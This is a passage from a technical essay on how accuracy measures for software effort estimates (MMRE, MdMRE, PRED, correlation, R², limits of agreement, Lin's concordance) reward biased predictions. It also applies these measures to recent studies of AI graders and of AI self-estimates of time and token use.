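The smallest change is to use MdMRE, the median of the MREs, which many studies already report. It doesn't depend on how large the largest MREs are, which removes most of the penalty on severe overestimates. But each error is still divided by the actual value, so some of the bias remains. If half the projects have an MRE of at most 0.4, their actual efforts lie between p/1.4 and p/0.6, a range that extends further above p than below it. A model gets the best MdMRE by setting p a little low, so that this range covers the middle of the distribution. For the lognormal case, the best prediction is 23% below the mean. The table also shows a worse problem. A model that predicts the mean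 and one that predicts 42% below it both have an MdMRE of 0.42, so MdMRE no longer favours the low model but can't be used to reject it.

Balanced relative error, which Miyazaki and colleagues proposed, divides the error by whichever is smaller, the actual or the predicted value:

BRE = |a − p| / min(a, p)

For an overestimate this is the same as MRE, and for an underestimate it is the same as MER. Shepperd and MacDonell's two predictions, 100 for an actual value of 10 and 10 for an actual value of 100, now both score 9. If effort is lognormal, the best prediction is the median, because the lognormal curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, but this is not guaranteed for other distributions. The drawback is that the error is now unbounded in both directions. A model that predicts 0.1 months for a 10-month project has a balanced error of 99, so one severe underestimate can dominate the average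 as easily as one severe overestimate.

The logarithm of z treats the two directions equally and grows much more slowly. A prediction ten times too high has a ln z of +2.3, and one ten times too low has a ln z of −2.3. Tofallis recommends it in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, the 2015 paper whose title describes the aim. How the researcher combines the logarithms determines the target:

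- The mean of their absolute values has its lowest expected value at the median, whatever the shape of the distribution. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the outcomes, so the middle one stays in the middle.
- The mean of their squares is lowest at the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values. Minimising squared errors always gives an average, and an average of logarithms turns back into a geometric mean.

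For a constant prediction on the ten projects, the first gives any value between 50 and 60 person-months and the second gives 45.3. Both are far more sensible than 20, the value that minimises MMRE. In the lognormal case, both give the same value, 16% below the mean. Under the same assumptions as before, with samples of 30 projects and a rival model whose predictions are 41% too low, choosing the model with the lower squared logarithmic error would identify the true model in about 78% of samples, compared with under 5% for MMRE.

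Logarithmic errors, like MER, are undefined when a model predicts zero effort. Jørgensen also notes that people find them less intuitive than percentages, though converting them back helps. If ln z has an average absolute value of 0.48, the model is typically off by a factor of e^0.48, or about 1.6. Minimising logarithmic errors also gives predictions near the median or the geometric mean, which are somewhat low for a researcher who needs the mean.

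The fourth repair is to divide by something that is neither the actual nor the predicted effort. Myrtveit and colleagues propose dividing each residual by the project's size in function points, a count of what the software does for its users, and then taking the standard deviation. They call the result the relative standard deviation:

RSD = √( Σ((a − p) / x)² / (n − 1) ), where x is the size in function points

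Like MMRE, this keeps large projects from dominating the score, but a project's weight doesn't depend on its actual effort. A project that happened to take very little effort therefore gets no extra weight. Because the errors are squared and the weights are fixed in advance, the best prediction for a given size is the mean effort of projects of that size. Of the measures in this section, this measure suits a least-squares model best. However, it works only for models with a single size measure as the predictor, and it is still sensitive to large errors.

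MER, in the last row of the table, ranks the mean above the two lower predictions, but it overcorrects, and the prediction with the best MER in the lognormal case is 20% above the mean. In Gneiting's simulation, the optimist scored best when errors were divided by the forecast, with 0.87 against 0.97 for the forecaster who knew the true mean.

### What low predictions cost

Shepperd and MacDonell observe that real project estimates are usually over-optimistic, and so too low. Because MMRE also favours low predictions, a researcher who uses it to select models is likely to recommend tools that repeat the mistake managers already make.

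In the lognormal case, suppose a company budgets each project at the prediction that minimises MMRE, which is 58% of the mean. Nearly three projects in four will overrun, and over many projects the total effort will be about 1.7 times the total budget. If the company budgets each project at its mean instead, more than a third will still overrun, but the projects that come in under budget will offset the overruns. Yet the lower predictions have the better MMRE, 0.45 against 0.67 for the mean.

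*Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* points out that the (−1)-median of a sum is not the sum of the separate (−1)-medians. If a manager adds up the predictions that are best for each task by MMRE, the total will not be the best prediction for the whole project by MMRE. Means do add up, which is a practical reason to use them when the predictions feed into a budget.

People who know how others will judge their estimates can also exploit the bias. Jørgensen shows this for a related measure, the average of (a − p)/a, which keeps the sign of each error and which managers use to report overruns. For the 236-hour project above, an estimator who always gives the true mean appears to overestimate by 28% on average. (Jørgensen's paper gives this average as −28% but mistakenly describes it as "larger than zero".) To get an average of zero, the estimator has to give about 185 hours. The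 estimate that gives the best MMRE is lower still, at 162 hours. The more uncertain the work is, the more the estimator gains by lowering the number, so the incentive is strongest where a manager most needs an honest estimate.

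## What PRED counts and what it ignores

Lowering every estimate improves PRED much less than it improves MMRE, because PRED doesn't average the errors. It only counts the predictions whose MRE is within the tolerance and treats all the others as misses.

Kitchenham and colleagues point out that PRED(25) can't distinguish a model whose predictions are off by 26% from one whose predictions are off by 260%. Within the tolerance, an error of 1% also counts the same as one of 24%. The model in the ten-project example is off by 10% every time, so its PRED(25) is 100%. If it were off by 24% every time, its PRED(25) would still be 100%, but its MMRE would rise from 0.10 to 0.24 and its MAR from 5.5 to 13.2 person-months.

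PRED also ignores the direction of the errors. *Propose-Specific Information Related to Prediction Level at x* (2022) shows this with invented predictions for 28 projects. Nearly all the predictions in one set are too high and all those in another are too low, yet both sets have the same PRED(25). A manager who budgeted with the high set would usually have money left over, while one who used the low set would overrun every time. The paper recommends reporting a number called sig alongside PRED. Sig simplifies to the share of overestimates minus the share of underestimates, so it runs from −1 to +1 and is zero for the ten-project example. It ignores the size of the errors, so a prediction one hour too high counts as much as one ten times too high.

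PRED is still widely used despite these gaps. The 2022 paper cites a review by Asad Ali and Carmine Gravino of 75 studies that used machine learning to predict effort. Of these, 69% reported PRED(25), second only to MMRE at 92%.

### The cliff at the threshold

If a project took 100 person-months, a prediction of 125 is a hit and a prediction of 126 is a miss. In a test set of ten projects, that miss lowers PRED by 10 percentage points, and a prediction of 1,125 would lower it by the same amount.

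PRED's sharp cutoff matters when a model has to predict the same number for all ten projects in the example. The constant with the lowest MMRE was 20 person-months. The constant with the highest PRED(25) is 75, which scores 50% because it is within 25% of the projects that took 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 months. The 60-month and 100-month projects only just qualify, with an MRE of exactly 0.25 each. Predicting 74 loses the 100-month project and predicting 76 loses the 60-month one, so either change cuts the score to 40%. Predicting 75 gives an MMRE of 1.29, which is worse than the MMRE of 1 from predicting zero.

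Changing the tolerance can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model is off by 28% on all ten projects, and another is off by 10% on six projects and by 60% on the other four. PRED(25) is 0% for the first model and 60% for the second. PRED(30) is 100% for the first and still 60% for the second.

Errors in real data are more spread out, so the jumps are usually smaller, but the choice of tolerance still matters. If effort is lognormal with a σ of 0.6, as in the earlier calculations, a model that predicts the mean has an expected PRED(25) of 31%, a PRED(30) of 37% and a PRED(50) of 57%. A reader who compares the PRED(50) of one study with the PRED(25) of another could mistake a difference in tolerance for a difference in accuracy.

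Researchers use very different tolerances. *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation* (2025), which tests cooperating language-model agents on tasks from software projects, reports PRED(50). A loose tolerance is reasonable here because agile teams often rate tasks in story points, which are mostly small whole numbers. If the team rated a task at 3 points, a prediction of 2 or 4 is 33% off, so with PRED(25) a whole-number prediction for a task of 1, 2 or 3 points has to be exactly right to count. But the customary pass mark of 75% is for PRED(25), and a PRED(50) of 75% is a much weaker result.

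### How often a manager can rely on an estimate

PRED has a plain meaning that MMRE lacks, because it estimates a probability. If a model has a PRED(25) of 75% and predicts 40 months for a new project that resembles the test projects, there is about a 75% chance that the project will take between 32 and 53 months. This is a simple probability statement about a future estimate, so Kitchenham and colleagues are too harsh on PRED when they object that the customary pass marks for MMRE and PRED don't support such statements. But PRED covers only one range, and it doesn't measure how large the errors on the other 25% of projects could be.

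For a manager working from an estimate, the range that PRED(25) accepts is lopsided. If the estimate is 1,000 hours, the project counts as a hit if it takes between 800 and 1,333 hours, so an overrun of 33% is a hit and a saving of 21% is a miss. Kitchenham and colleagues prefer to count the projects whose actual effort is within 25% of the estimate, which here means 750 to 1,250 hours. Like MER, this version is easier to use for planning because it measures error relative to the estimate.

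Neither version treats overestimates and underestimates as managers do. Jørgensen describes a project manager who had overestimated a project by 20% and considered the estimate much more accurate than a 20% underestimate. The manager knew that the team could easily have used up all the estimated hours, whereas a team with too few hours has no such option.

Jørgensen recommends fitting the measure to its purpose. For example, a company that worries about large overruns could count the projects that exceeded their estimates by more than both 30% and 500 hours. This is still a pass-or-fail count, but the company has a reason for its cutoff, whereas nobody has given a comparable reason for PRED's 25%.

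### Does PRED measure how peaked the errors are?

Kitchenham and colleagues argue that PRED(25) measures the kurtosis of z, the ratio of predicted to actual effort. They take kurtosis to describe how sharply a distribution peaks around its centre. Its formula is

kurtosis = average of (z − mean of z)⁴ / (variance of z)²

and it equals 3 for any normal distribution. Their argument is that a distribution with a sharper peak than the normal has more values close to its mean, so more predictions fall within 25% of the actual value, while a flatter distribution has fewer.

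This works when the distributions being compared have the same centre and the same fairly large spread. If z has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, PRED(25) is 29% for a uniform distribution, 38% for a normal one and 51% for a sharply peaked Laplace distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.125, PRED(25) is 100% for the uniform, 95% for the normal and 94% for the Laplace. The order reverses because the whole uniform distribution now fits inside the tolerance, while the other two have tails that extend beyond it.

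PRED also depends on the centre and spread of z, which don't affect kurtosis. In the ten-project example, half the values of z are 1.1 and half are 0.9. Their kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible, and PRED(25) is 100%. If every error grows from 10% to 30%, z becomes 1.3 or 0.7, the kurtosis is still 1, and PRED(25) falls to 0%. Doubling all the original predictions also gives a kurtosis of 1 and a PRED(25) of 0%.

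Kurtosis is not a reliable measure of peakedness. According to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, a distribution with a perfectly flat top can have infinite kurtosis, and kurtosis is better understood as a measure of outliers. PRED(25) is the share of z values between 0.75 and 1.25, so centre, spread and shape all affect it, but it ignores how extreme an outlier is. If the model in the example predicted 300 months for the 100-month project instead of 90, the kurtosis of z would rise from 1 to 7.7 and PRED(25) would fall to 90%, whereas the claim implies that PRED(25) would rise.

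Kitchenham and colleagues also use their numerical example to link MMRE and PRED. They convert an MMRE of 0.5 into a standard deviation of 0.40 instead of 0.63, because the journal version of the paper prints the constant upside down, as √(π/2) instead of √(2/π). Using 0.40, they get a PRED(25) of 46%. With the correct standard deviation of 0.63, the tolerance of 0.25 is only 0.4 standard deviations. About 31% of a normal distribution lies within that distance of its mean, so PRED(25) should be 31%.

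The corrected formula still does badly on real projects. The table shows its results for the three models that Kitchenham and colleagues fitted to the Desharnais data.

| Model | MMRE | PRED(25) from the formula | Observed PRED(25) | Median z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.697 | 23% | 42% | 1.045 |
| Median regression | 0.652 | 24% | 42% | 1.000 |
| Least squares on logarithms | 0.599 | 26% | 37% | 0.904 |

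The observed scores are 11 to 19 points higher than the formula gives, probably because a few severe overestimates raise the MMRE without changing the number of hits. The formula also ranks the logarithmic model first, although that model has the lowest PRED(25) of the three.

Kitchenham and colleagues attribute this reversal to the two measures describing different properties, spread and peakedness. The medians suggest a simpler explanation. Half of the logarithmic model's predictions were more than 9.6% too low, so its z values are centred further from 1 than those of the other models, and more of them may fall below 0.75. The gap could also be due to chance. With 81 projects, 42% is 34 hits and 37% is 30, a difference of four. Even if the models disagreed only on four projects, all hit by least squares and missed by the logarithmic model, equally good models would produce a split that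 uneven one time in eight.

### The prediction with the highest expected PRED

A prediction p is a hit under PRED(25) when the actual effort is between 0.8p and 1.333p. On a logarithmic scale, this range runs from ln p − 0.223 to ln p + 0.288, so its length is always 0.511. The best p under PRED(25) is the one whose range is most likely to contain the actual effort.

A modal interval is the interval of a given length that captures the most probability. Gneiting shows that when the tolerance is a fixed distance, the best prediction is the midpoint of this interval. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) proves that counting hits and misses is essentially the only way to score forecasts that always ranks the modal interval best. Someone who wants the most probable range of a fixed length should therefore use a measure like PRED, which an average of errors cannot replace.

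For lognormal effort, the range captures the most when its middle is at μ, the centre of the bell curve. The middle of the range is ln p + 0.032, so

ln p = μ − 0.032, which gives p = 0.968 × e^μ

The best prediction under PRED(25) is 3% below the median, however uncertain the effort is. It is below the median because a prediction can be too low by a factor of 1.33 and still be a hit, but too high only by a factor of 1.25. With a σ of 0.6, it is 19% below the mean, while the best prediction under MMRE is 42% below the mean.

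A looser tolerance lowers the prediction that maximizes PRED. For a tolerance t, written as a fraction, that prediction is √(1 − t²) times the median, which is 5% below the median for PRED(30) and 13% below for PRED(50). PRED(100) would be useless, because a prediction of zero has an MRE of exactly 1 and would count as a hit on every project.

PRED doesn't always favour low predictions, though. The best constant for the ten-project example was 75 months, well above the mean of 55. The efforts are evenly spaced from 10 to 100, and a higher prediction captures more of them because its tolerance is wider in months. The best prediction for PRED is below the mean only where most projects are fairly small and a few are very large, as in real effort data.

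### Would PRED pick the true model?

The simulation by Foss and colleagues showed that MMRE can give a better score to a model that predicts too low than to the true model. PRED can do the same, but mainly when the predictions are only slightly low. If the true model again predicts the mean and σ is 0.6, a model that predicts 19% less has the highest expected PRED(25).

| Prediction | Expected PRED(25) | Expected MMRE |
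|---|---|---|
| 50% above the mean | 20% | 1.23 |
| Mean | 31% | 0.67 |
| 20% below the mean | 33% | 0.52 |
| 41% below the mean | 29% | 0.45 |

Under these assumptions, a rival that predicts 41% below the true model would have the better PRED(25) in about 26% of samples of 500 projects, and one that predicts 20% below it would in about 78%. Both would have a better MMRE than the true model in practically every sample of that size. If the true model predicted the median instead of the mean, a rival 41% below it would have the better PRED(25) in fewer than 1% of samples.

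The rival 20% below the mean scores better on PRED because of bias, not just noise. With 5,000 projects per sample, it would win more than 99% of the time. As with MMRE, whether this is a fault depends on the target. A manager who needs the mean for a budget should not choose a model by PRED, but one who wants an estimate that is close as often as possible would be right to pick the mildly low model. PRED's target is also much nearer than MMRE's to what people usually want, since a prediction 3% below the median is too low only slightly more often than too high.

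### How far chance moves the score

PRED reduces each error to a hit or a miss, so each project adds little information and the score is noisy in small samples. If h is the true hit rate and the test set has n independent projects, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed score and the true rate, is

standard error = √( h(1 − h) / n )

For a true PRED score of 31%, the standard error is 8.4 percentage points with 30 projects and 2.1 points with 500. With 30 projects, scores between about 14% and 48% would be unsurprising. Halving the standard error takes four times as many projects, and few public effort data sets are large enough for a precise estimate.

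The usual pass mark of 75% is hard to apply to such small samples. On test sets of 30 projects, a model with a true hit rate of exactly 75% would reach it only about half the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would reach it about one time in eight.

Comparisons between models are noisy too. Under the assumptions of the last table, a model that predicts 20% less than the true model would have the better PRED(25) in about 51% of samples of 30 projects, tie in 14% and lose in 35%. A model that predicts 41% less would have the better PRED(25) in about 39% of samples, but the better MMRE in more than 95%. PRED is therefore less likely than MMRE to favor a model that predicts far too low, but on samples this small, choosing by PRED is not much better than tossing a coin. A narrow win on PRED in a typical effort study is weak evidence that a model is better.

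The standard error formula fails when PRED is 0% or 100%. In the ten-project example, all ten predictions are hits, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certainly 100%. But a model with a true rate of 75% would hit all ten projects about 6% of the time, so ten hits alone can't rule out a rate that low.

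## What correlation rewards and what it cannot see

MMRE and PRED compare each prediction with its actual value. Pearson's r measures only how predicted and actual values vary together around their respective averages, so a model can have a high r even if none of its predictions is close to the actual value.

### Doubling every prediction

Suppose someone replaces every prediction p with c + kp, where c and k are fixed numbers. The mean prediction changes from P to c + kP, so each prediction's deviation from the mean becomes

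(c + kp) − (c + kP) = k(p − P)

The constant c has dropped out. The multiplier k appears in the numerator of r and, as √(k²), in the denominator, so a positive k cancels and a negative k turns r into −r. If k is zero, all the predictions are the same, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and r is undefined. So the constant predictions of 20, 55 and 75 months in earlier sections have an MMRE and a PRED, but no correlation.

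The table applies three such changes to the model in the ten-project example.

| Predictions | r | MMRE | PRED(25) | MAR (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% | 5.5 |
| Doubled | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0% | 54.0 |
| Halved | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0% | 27.8 |
| 100 months added to each | 0.98 | 2.93 | 0% | 99.5 |

Each doubled prediction is either 80% or 120% too high. A company that budgeted from these predictions would set aside 1,090 person-months for 550 person-months of work, but r would not reveal the error because doubling the predictions does not change it.

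Correlation is highest when the points on a plot of predicted against actual values lie on any straight line that slopes upwards. A model can put the projects in the right order and still fall short of this maximum. One that predicted the square of the actual effort, from 100 months for the smallest project to 10,000 for the largest, would order all ten correctly, but its r would be 0.975 because the points would lie on a curve. The original model has a slightly higher r of 0.977, although it puts three neighbouring pairs of projects in the wrong order.

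### When the blindness is harmless

Doubling every prediction does no harm when a manager only has to decide which of several projects is biggest, or when a firm wants its most experienced leader on whichever job looks largest. For these uses, someone judging by MMRE or PRED would reject a good model for a fault that doesn't matter. A rank correlation suits such decisions even better than r because it uses only the order of the values.

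The blindness is also harmless if the user can correct the predictions before using them. For the doubled predictions, the straight line that best recovers the actual effort is

corrected prediction = 1.2 + 0.49 × prediction

After this correction, the sum of squared residuals is 381, slightly lower than the original model's 385. So r measures how good a model could be after the best straight-line correction, while MMRE and PRED measure how good it is now. Kitchenham and colleagues point out that a simple adjustment can fix a consistently biased model, which is a reason to look at r as well as MMRE.

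But the line above corrects the predictions using the actual effort of the same ten projects, which nobody knows when the predictions are needed. A firm would have to fit the line to finished projects and hope that the bias stays the same on new ones. Correlation is the wrong measure for a firm that has no such records or whose projects are changing, because that firm has to use the predictions uncorrected.

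### Several numbers called R-squared

Many papers report "R²", and they don't all mean the same thing. The simplest version is the square of Pearson's r, written r² here. Another version, the coefficient of determination, compares the residuals with the spread of the actual values:

R² = 1 − Σ(a − p)² / Σ(a − A)²

The denominator is the sum of squared errors of a model that always predicts the mean actual value, A. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, zero means they are no better than predicting the mean, and a negative value means they are worse. The name confuses people because a squared number can't be negative, but this R² isn't calculated by squaring another number.

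For the original model in the example, r² is 0.954 and R² is 0.953. Doubling the predictions leaves r² at 0.954 but lowers R² to −3.59.

*Beware of R2* (Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler, 2015) discusses the same confusion in chemistry, where researchers predict properties of molecules such as solubility or toxicity. It mentions a review by Kvålseth that found eight definitions of R². When an ordinary least-squares line is scored on the data used to fit it, r² and R² are equal, which is probably why people treat them as one number. On new data they can differ, but r² is never smaller, because it is the R² a model would get after the best straight-line correction to its predictions, and one possible correction is to leave them unchanged. Alexander and colleagues object to reporting r² as the test score because doing so involves fitting a second model to the test data.

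The gap between the two can be written out exactly. With s_a and s_p for the standard deviations of the actual and predicted values,

R² = r² − (r − s_p/s_a)² − ((P − A)/s_a)²

The second term penalizes predictions that are too spread out or too bunched together, and the last penalizes predictions that are too high or too low on average. Neither fault changes r. For the doubled predictions, the penalties are 1.01 and 3.53, which reduce 0.954 to −3.59.

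According to Alexander and colleagues, the statistics language R and at least some versions of Excel switch to a third formula for R² without warning when the user forces a fitted line through zero. The denominator becomes Σa², the sum of squared errors from predicting zero every time, which is a very easy baseline to beat. Predicting 55 months for all ten projects gives an R² of exactly 0 by the standard formula and 0.79 by this one.

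The name R² can refer to either the squared correlation or the residual version. metrica, an R package with more than 80 scoring functions, uses R² for the squared correlation and calls the residual version the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. Alexander and colleagues recommend calling the residual version R². A negative R² can't be a squared correlation, but a reader can't tell whether an R² of 0.95 rules out doubled predictions unless the paper prints its formula.

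The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency comes from hydrology, where it is used to score models of river flow. Krause, Boyle and Bäse (2005), in *Comparison of different efficiency criteria for hydrological model assessment*, tested r² on daily flow records from a small German river basin between November 1990 and April 1991. They first multiplied every recorded flow by 0.7 and treated the results as a model's predictions. Every prediction was 30% too low, but r² was 1.0.

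They then multiplied each day's flow by a random number between 0.1 and 3.0, and did this 10,000 times to get 10,000 bad models. The highest r² among them was 0.93, but that model's Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was −1.66, so predicting the average flow every day would have been much better. The r² was probably this high because the record has only a few flood peaks, and a model that happens to exaggerate all of them by a similar factor will correlate well with the real flow.

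The residual version of R² doesn't reliably reveal bias, though. In the first test, with every flow predicted 30% too low, the efficiency was still 0.85. Setting each prediction for the ten projects to exactly 70% of the actual effort gives an R² of 0.58. The river's score is higher because its flow varies more relative to its average, so the baseline of always predicting the average has larger errors compared with the model's.

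Krause and colleagues propose a weighted r². They fit a line of predicted against actual values and multiply r² by the slope, or by 1 divided by the slope if the slope is above 1. This gives 0.70 for the underpredicted river and 0.49 for the doubled predictions in the example. But adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the slope. With 100 months added to each prediction, the weighted r² is 0.92, so users also need to check the intercept, as the paper advises.

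### One project of 1,000 months

Correlation has another weakness, which the residual version of R² shares. One very large project can hide poor predictions for all the others. If nine projects took 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 person-months, and a model's predictions alternate between 60 and 40, starting and ending with 60, the predictions have no connection with size and r is exactly 0. If a tenth project took 1,000 person-months and the model predicts it perfectly, r rises to about 0.996, although the other nine predictions are unchanged.

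| Measure | Nine projects | With the 1,000-month project |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | 0.996 |
| R² from residuals | −0.15 | 0.99 |
| MMRE | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| PRED(25) | 33% | 40% |
| MAR (months) | 23.3 | 21.0 |

A perfect prediction should improve every score, and this one does. MMRE, PRED and MAR improve by about as much as one good result in ten should improve them, but r rises from 0 to nearly 1. The large project is 855 months above the average actual value and 854 above the average prediction, and the product of these two differences makes up 90% of the numerator of r.

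The new r correctly reflects that the model can tell a 1,000-month project from a 50-month one. But that distinction is easy, and the model is as useless as before on the other nine projects. Always predicting 50 months for those nine would give a slightly better MAR, 22.2. Taking logarithms of both series brings the large value closer to the rest, but only lowers r to 0.80.

A general formula shows how much depends on the range. If the errors are unrelated to the actual values and have a standard deviation of s_e, then for a large test set

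r = 1 / √(1 + (s_e / s_a)²)

The same model, with errors that have a standard deviation of 20 months, gets an r of 0.45 if the actual efforts have a standard deviation of 10 months, 0.71 if it is 20, and 0.98 if it is 100. Alexander and colleagues give an example in which adding data with identical residuals raises R² from 0.49 to 0.79, because the new points cover a wider range. They recommend always reporting the typical size of the error in the units of the quantity being predicted.

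Correlations from two data sets therefore aren't comparable unless the actual values are about equally spread out. Effort data usually include a few very large projects, so effort models tend to have higher correlations than their accuracy warrants.

A narrow range, by contrast, can lower the correlation and make a reasonable model look useless. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the marks that two language models gave to students' work with reference marks from people. The correlation was about 0.48 on programming answers, but 0.00 for one model and −0.04 for the other on mathematics. According to the paper, both models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers, so there was hardly any variation to correlate. A correlation near zero can come from a grader that correctly gives good answers high marks or from one that never notices mistakes. Only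 the size of the errors on those answers could distinguish the two.

### Agreement is not correlation

Doctors often want to replace an awkward measuring instrument with a handier one, and researchers used to compare the two by calculating r. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) rejected the idea that r indicates agreement.

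Their example used two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out, in litres per minute. Across 17 people tested on both, the correlation was 0.94, yet the readings for the same person differed by up to 80 litres per minute, which they considered unacceptable in a clinic. They also mention a study of two ways to measure the gestational age of babies. The correlation was 0.85, but babies who were at 35 weeks by one method were anywhere from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other.

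Several of their objections match the ones above. Skinfold calipers pinch a fold of skin and so measure two thicknesses of fat. Plotting the full reading against half of it gives a correlation of 1.0, although nobody could use the two numbers interchangeably. On range, they split their subjects at 500 litres per minute and got an r of 0.88 below it and 0.90 above it, both lower than the 0.94 for everyone. It would be absurd, they point out, to conclude that the meters agree worse than average at both ends. (Only four of the 17 subjects were above 500, so the 0.90 is a shaky figure, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

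They also dismiss the significance test that usually comes with r. The test checks whether two series are related at all, and it would be surprising if two instruments built to measure the same thing were not. The estimates of an effort model that uses project size should likewise be related to actual effort, so a p-value below 0.001 only rules out a worthless model.

Bland and Altman recommend the limits of agreement instead of r. The researcher calculates the difference between the two readings for each person, then the mean and standard deviation of those differences. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. For the two meters, the limits were about −80 and +76 litres per minute. When the differences grow with the size of the quantity, as errors in effort usually do, Bland and Altman advise working with logarithms,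 which turns the limits into ratios. For the original model in the ten-project example, the predictions should fall between 0.81 and 1.22 times the actual effort. For the doubled predictions, the limits are 1.62 and 2.45. A manager can see from the second pair that the predictions are about twice the actual effort and would be quite good if halved.

The paper became one of the most cited in medicine, with more than 27,000 citations according to *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement* by Altman and Bland. In 1986 they blamed the habit of using r partly on imitation, since researchers often justify a method by saying that a published paper used it. In 1997 Shepperd gave the same reason for using MMRE.

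### Lin's concordance coefficient

Some researchers still want a single number between −1 and +1. Lin's concordance coefficient, introduced in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989), measures how close the points are to one particular line, the one where the predicted value equals the actual value. The formula, as in Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement*, is

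r_c = 2 s_ap / (s_a² + s_p² + (A − P)²)

Here s_ap is the covariance, the average of (a − A)(p − P), and s_a² and s_p² are the variances. For the doubled predictions the covariance is 1,595, the variances are 825 and 3,233, and the means differ by 54, so

r_c = 2 × 1,595 / (825 + 3,233 + 54²) = 3,190 / 6,974 = 0.46

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n in the variances and the covariance gives 0.48 instead of 0.46. VSNi's documentation for the statistics program Genstat gives the same coefficient as r multiplied by a correction factor, which is 1 only if the two series have the same mean and standard deviation. For the doubled predictions the factor is 0.47, so the coefficient is 0.977 × 0.47 = 0.46.

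| Predictions | r² | R² from residuals | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Doubled | 0.95 | −3.59 | 0.46 |
| Halved | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0.44 |
| 100 months added to each | 0.95 | −11.05 | 0.14 |

Concordance gives doubled and halved predictions almost the same score, while MMRE and R² both give the halved predictions a much better one. A researcher worried about MMRE's bias toward low predictions could therefore reasonably report concordance alongside it.

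Concordance is still subject to the range effect. For the nine projects with alternating predictions it is 0, and adding the 1,000-month project raises it to 0.996, the same as r. It also has no units and doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low, so a manager can't tell from a value of 0.46 whether to halve them or double them. The limits of agreement show this directly.

### Correlation in current tests of AI systems

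Researchers who test AI systems often compare a system's number with a person's or with a measured result, and many use r. Several studies from 2026 report enough other results to show what r missed.

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent on handwritten exam papers from a university computer graphics course. On 20 papers that the course's teacher had also marked, the correlation between the two totals was 0.97. The AI's totals were 0.68 marks higher on average, on an exam worth 20, and the limits of agreement ran from about 2.0 marks above the teacher to 0.7 below. The concordance works out at about 0.94, only slightly below the correlation, because 0.68 marks is small next to the spread of the students' totals. A difference of that size could still pass a student whom the teacher had placed just below the pass mark.

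Subtracting 0.68 from every total would have removed only a little over half of the bias on a separate set of 15 papers, where the AI's marks were 1.18 higher than the teacher's on average, with an r of 0.95. The exam totals also correlated highly even though, on two questions about refresh rates and frame rates, the AI and the teacher agreed little better than chance would predict. The reported agreement may also be too high, because AlGhamdi calculated it after reviewing the marks and revising seven of the AI's and eleven of the teacher's.

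Two systems with similar correlations can have errors of different sizes. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small open models' ratings of 300 answers, each scored out of 100, with the average of nine people's ratings. Llama 3 8B had an r of 0.28 and Qwen2.5 7B had 0.34, with 95% intervals of 0.15 to 0.41 and 0.18 to 0.49, which overlap too much to tell the models apart. But Llama's ratings were 23 points too high on average, and Qwen's were 10 points too high. The average size of the error was 27.7 points for Llama and 18.6 for Qwen, and those intervals don't overlap. Qwen is clearly the better choice for someone who needs the ratings themselves. For comparing answers, there is no strong reason to prefer either model, and both correlations are low enough that it's probably best to use neither.

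The actual values in both of these studies are opinions, and r depends on whose opinions they are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that both experts and paid crowdworkers had rated. One AI judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. This is less of a problem in effort estimation, where the actual values are the recorded hours of finished projects.

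The closest thing to effort estimation is a model predicting how long its own work will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four language models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed them. The ratio in the table is the median of z, the predicted time divided by the actual time.

| Model | r | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.55 | 6.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 3.60 |
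| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| OLMo3-7B | −0.06 | 0.55 |

GPT-5 has the highest r, but its typical estimate was six times too long, while Qwen3-8B's was only 22% too short. Neither r nor the median error is enough to choose an estimator by. Qwen3-8B's estimates had no significant relationship with the actual times, so its good median may be luck. GPT-5's estimates would improve a great deal if a user divided them by six, but with an r of 0.55, even the best straight-line correction would account for only about 30% of the variance in running times.

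The same study illustrates the range effect. When Garikaparthi asked models which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer, they were almost always right, because the durations often differed by a factor of two to four. On 26 pairs chosen to be hard, most with similar durations or misleading difficulty labels, the models were right between 46% and 58% of the time, which is close to chance. An r calculated over tasks lasting from 1 to 90 seconds mostly reflects the easy comparisons.

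In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models predict how many tokens (the chunks of text that AI companies charge for) they would use to fix each of 500 software problems. The highest correlation with actual use was 0.39. Because r can't show whether the predictions are too high or too low, they also plotted predicted against actual use. Every model usually guessed too low, most severely for input tokens, where actual use ran into the millions. They think the predictions could still give a rough early warning that a task will be expensive. A consistent bias wouldn't spoil that use, but a customer who took the predictions as a budget would run out on most tasks.

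## What one large error does to each measure

The language models in those studies were wrong on most tasks. When a model is close on nearly every project but badly wrong on one, the effect on its scores depends on which project that is and whether the prediction was too high or too low.

The model in the ten-project example is off by 10% on every project. Suppose someone copying out its predictions misplaces a decimal point, so that the prediction for the 10-month project changes from 11 months to 110, or the prediction for the 100-month project changes from 90 months to 9. A third, larger error changes the prediction for the 10-month project to 1,000 months. Each row of the table changes only one of the ten predictions.

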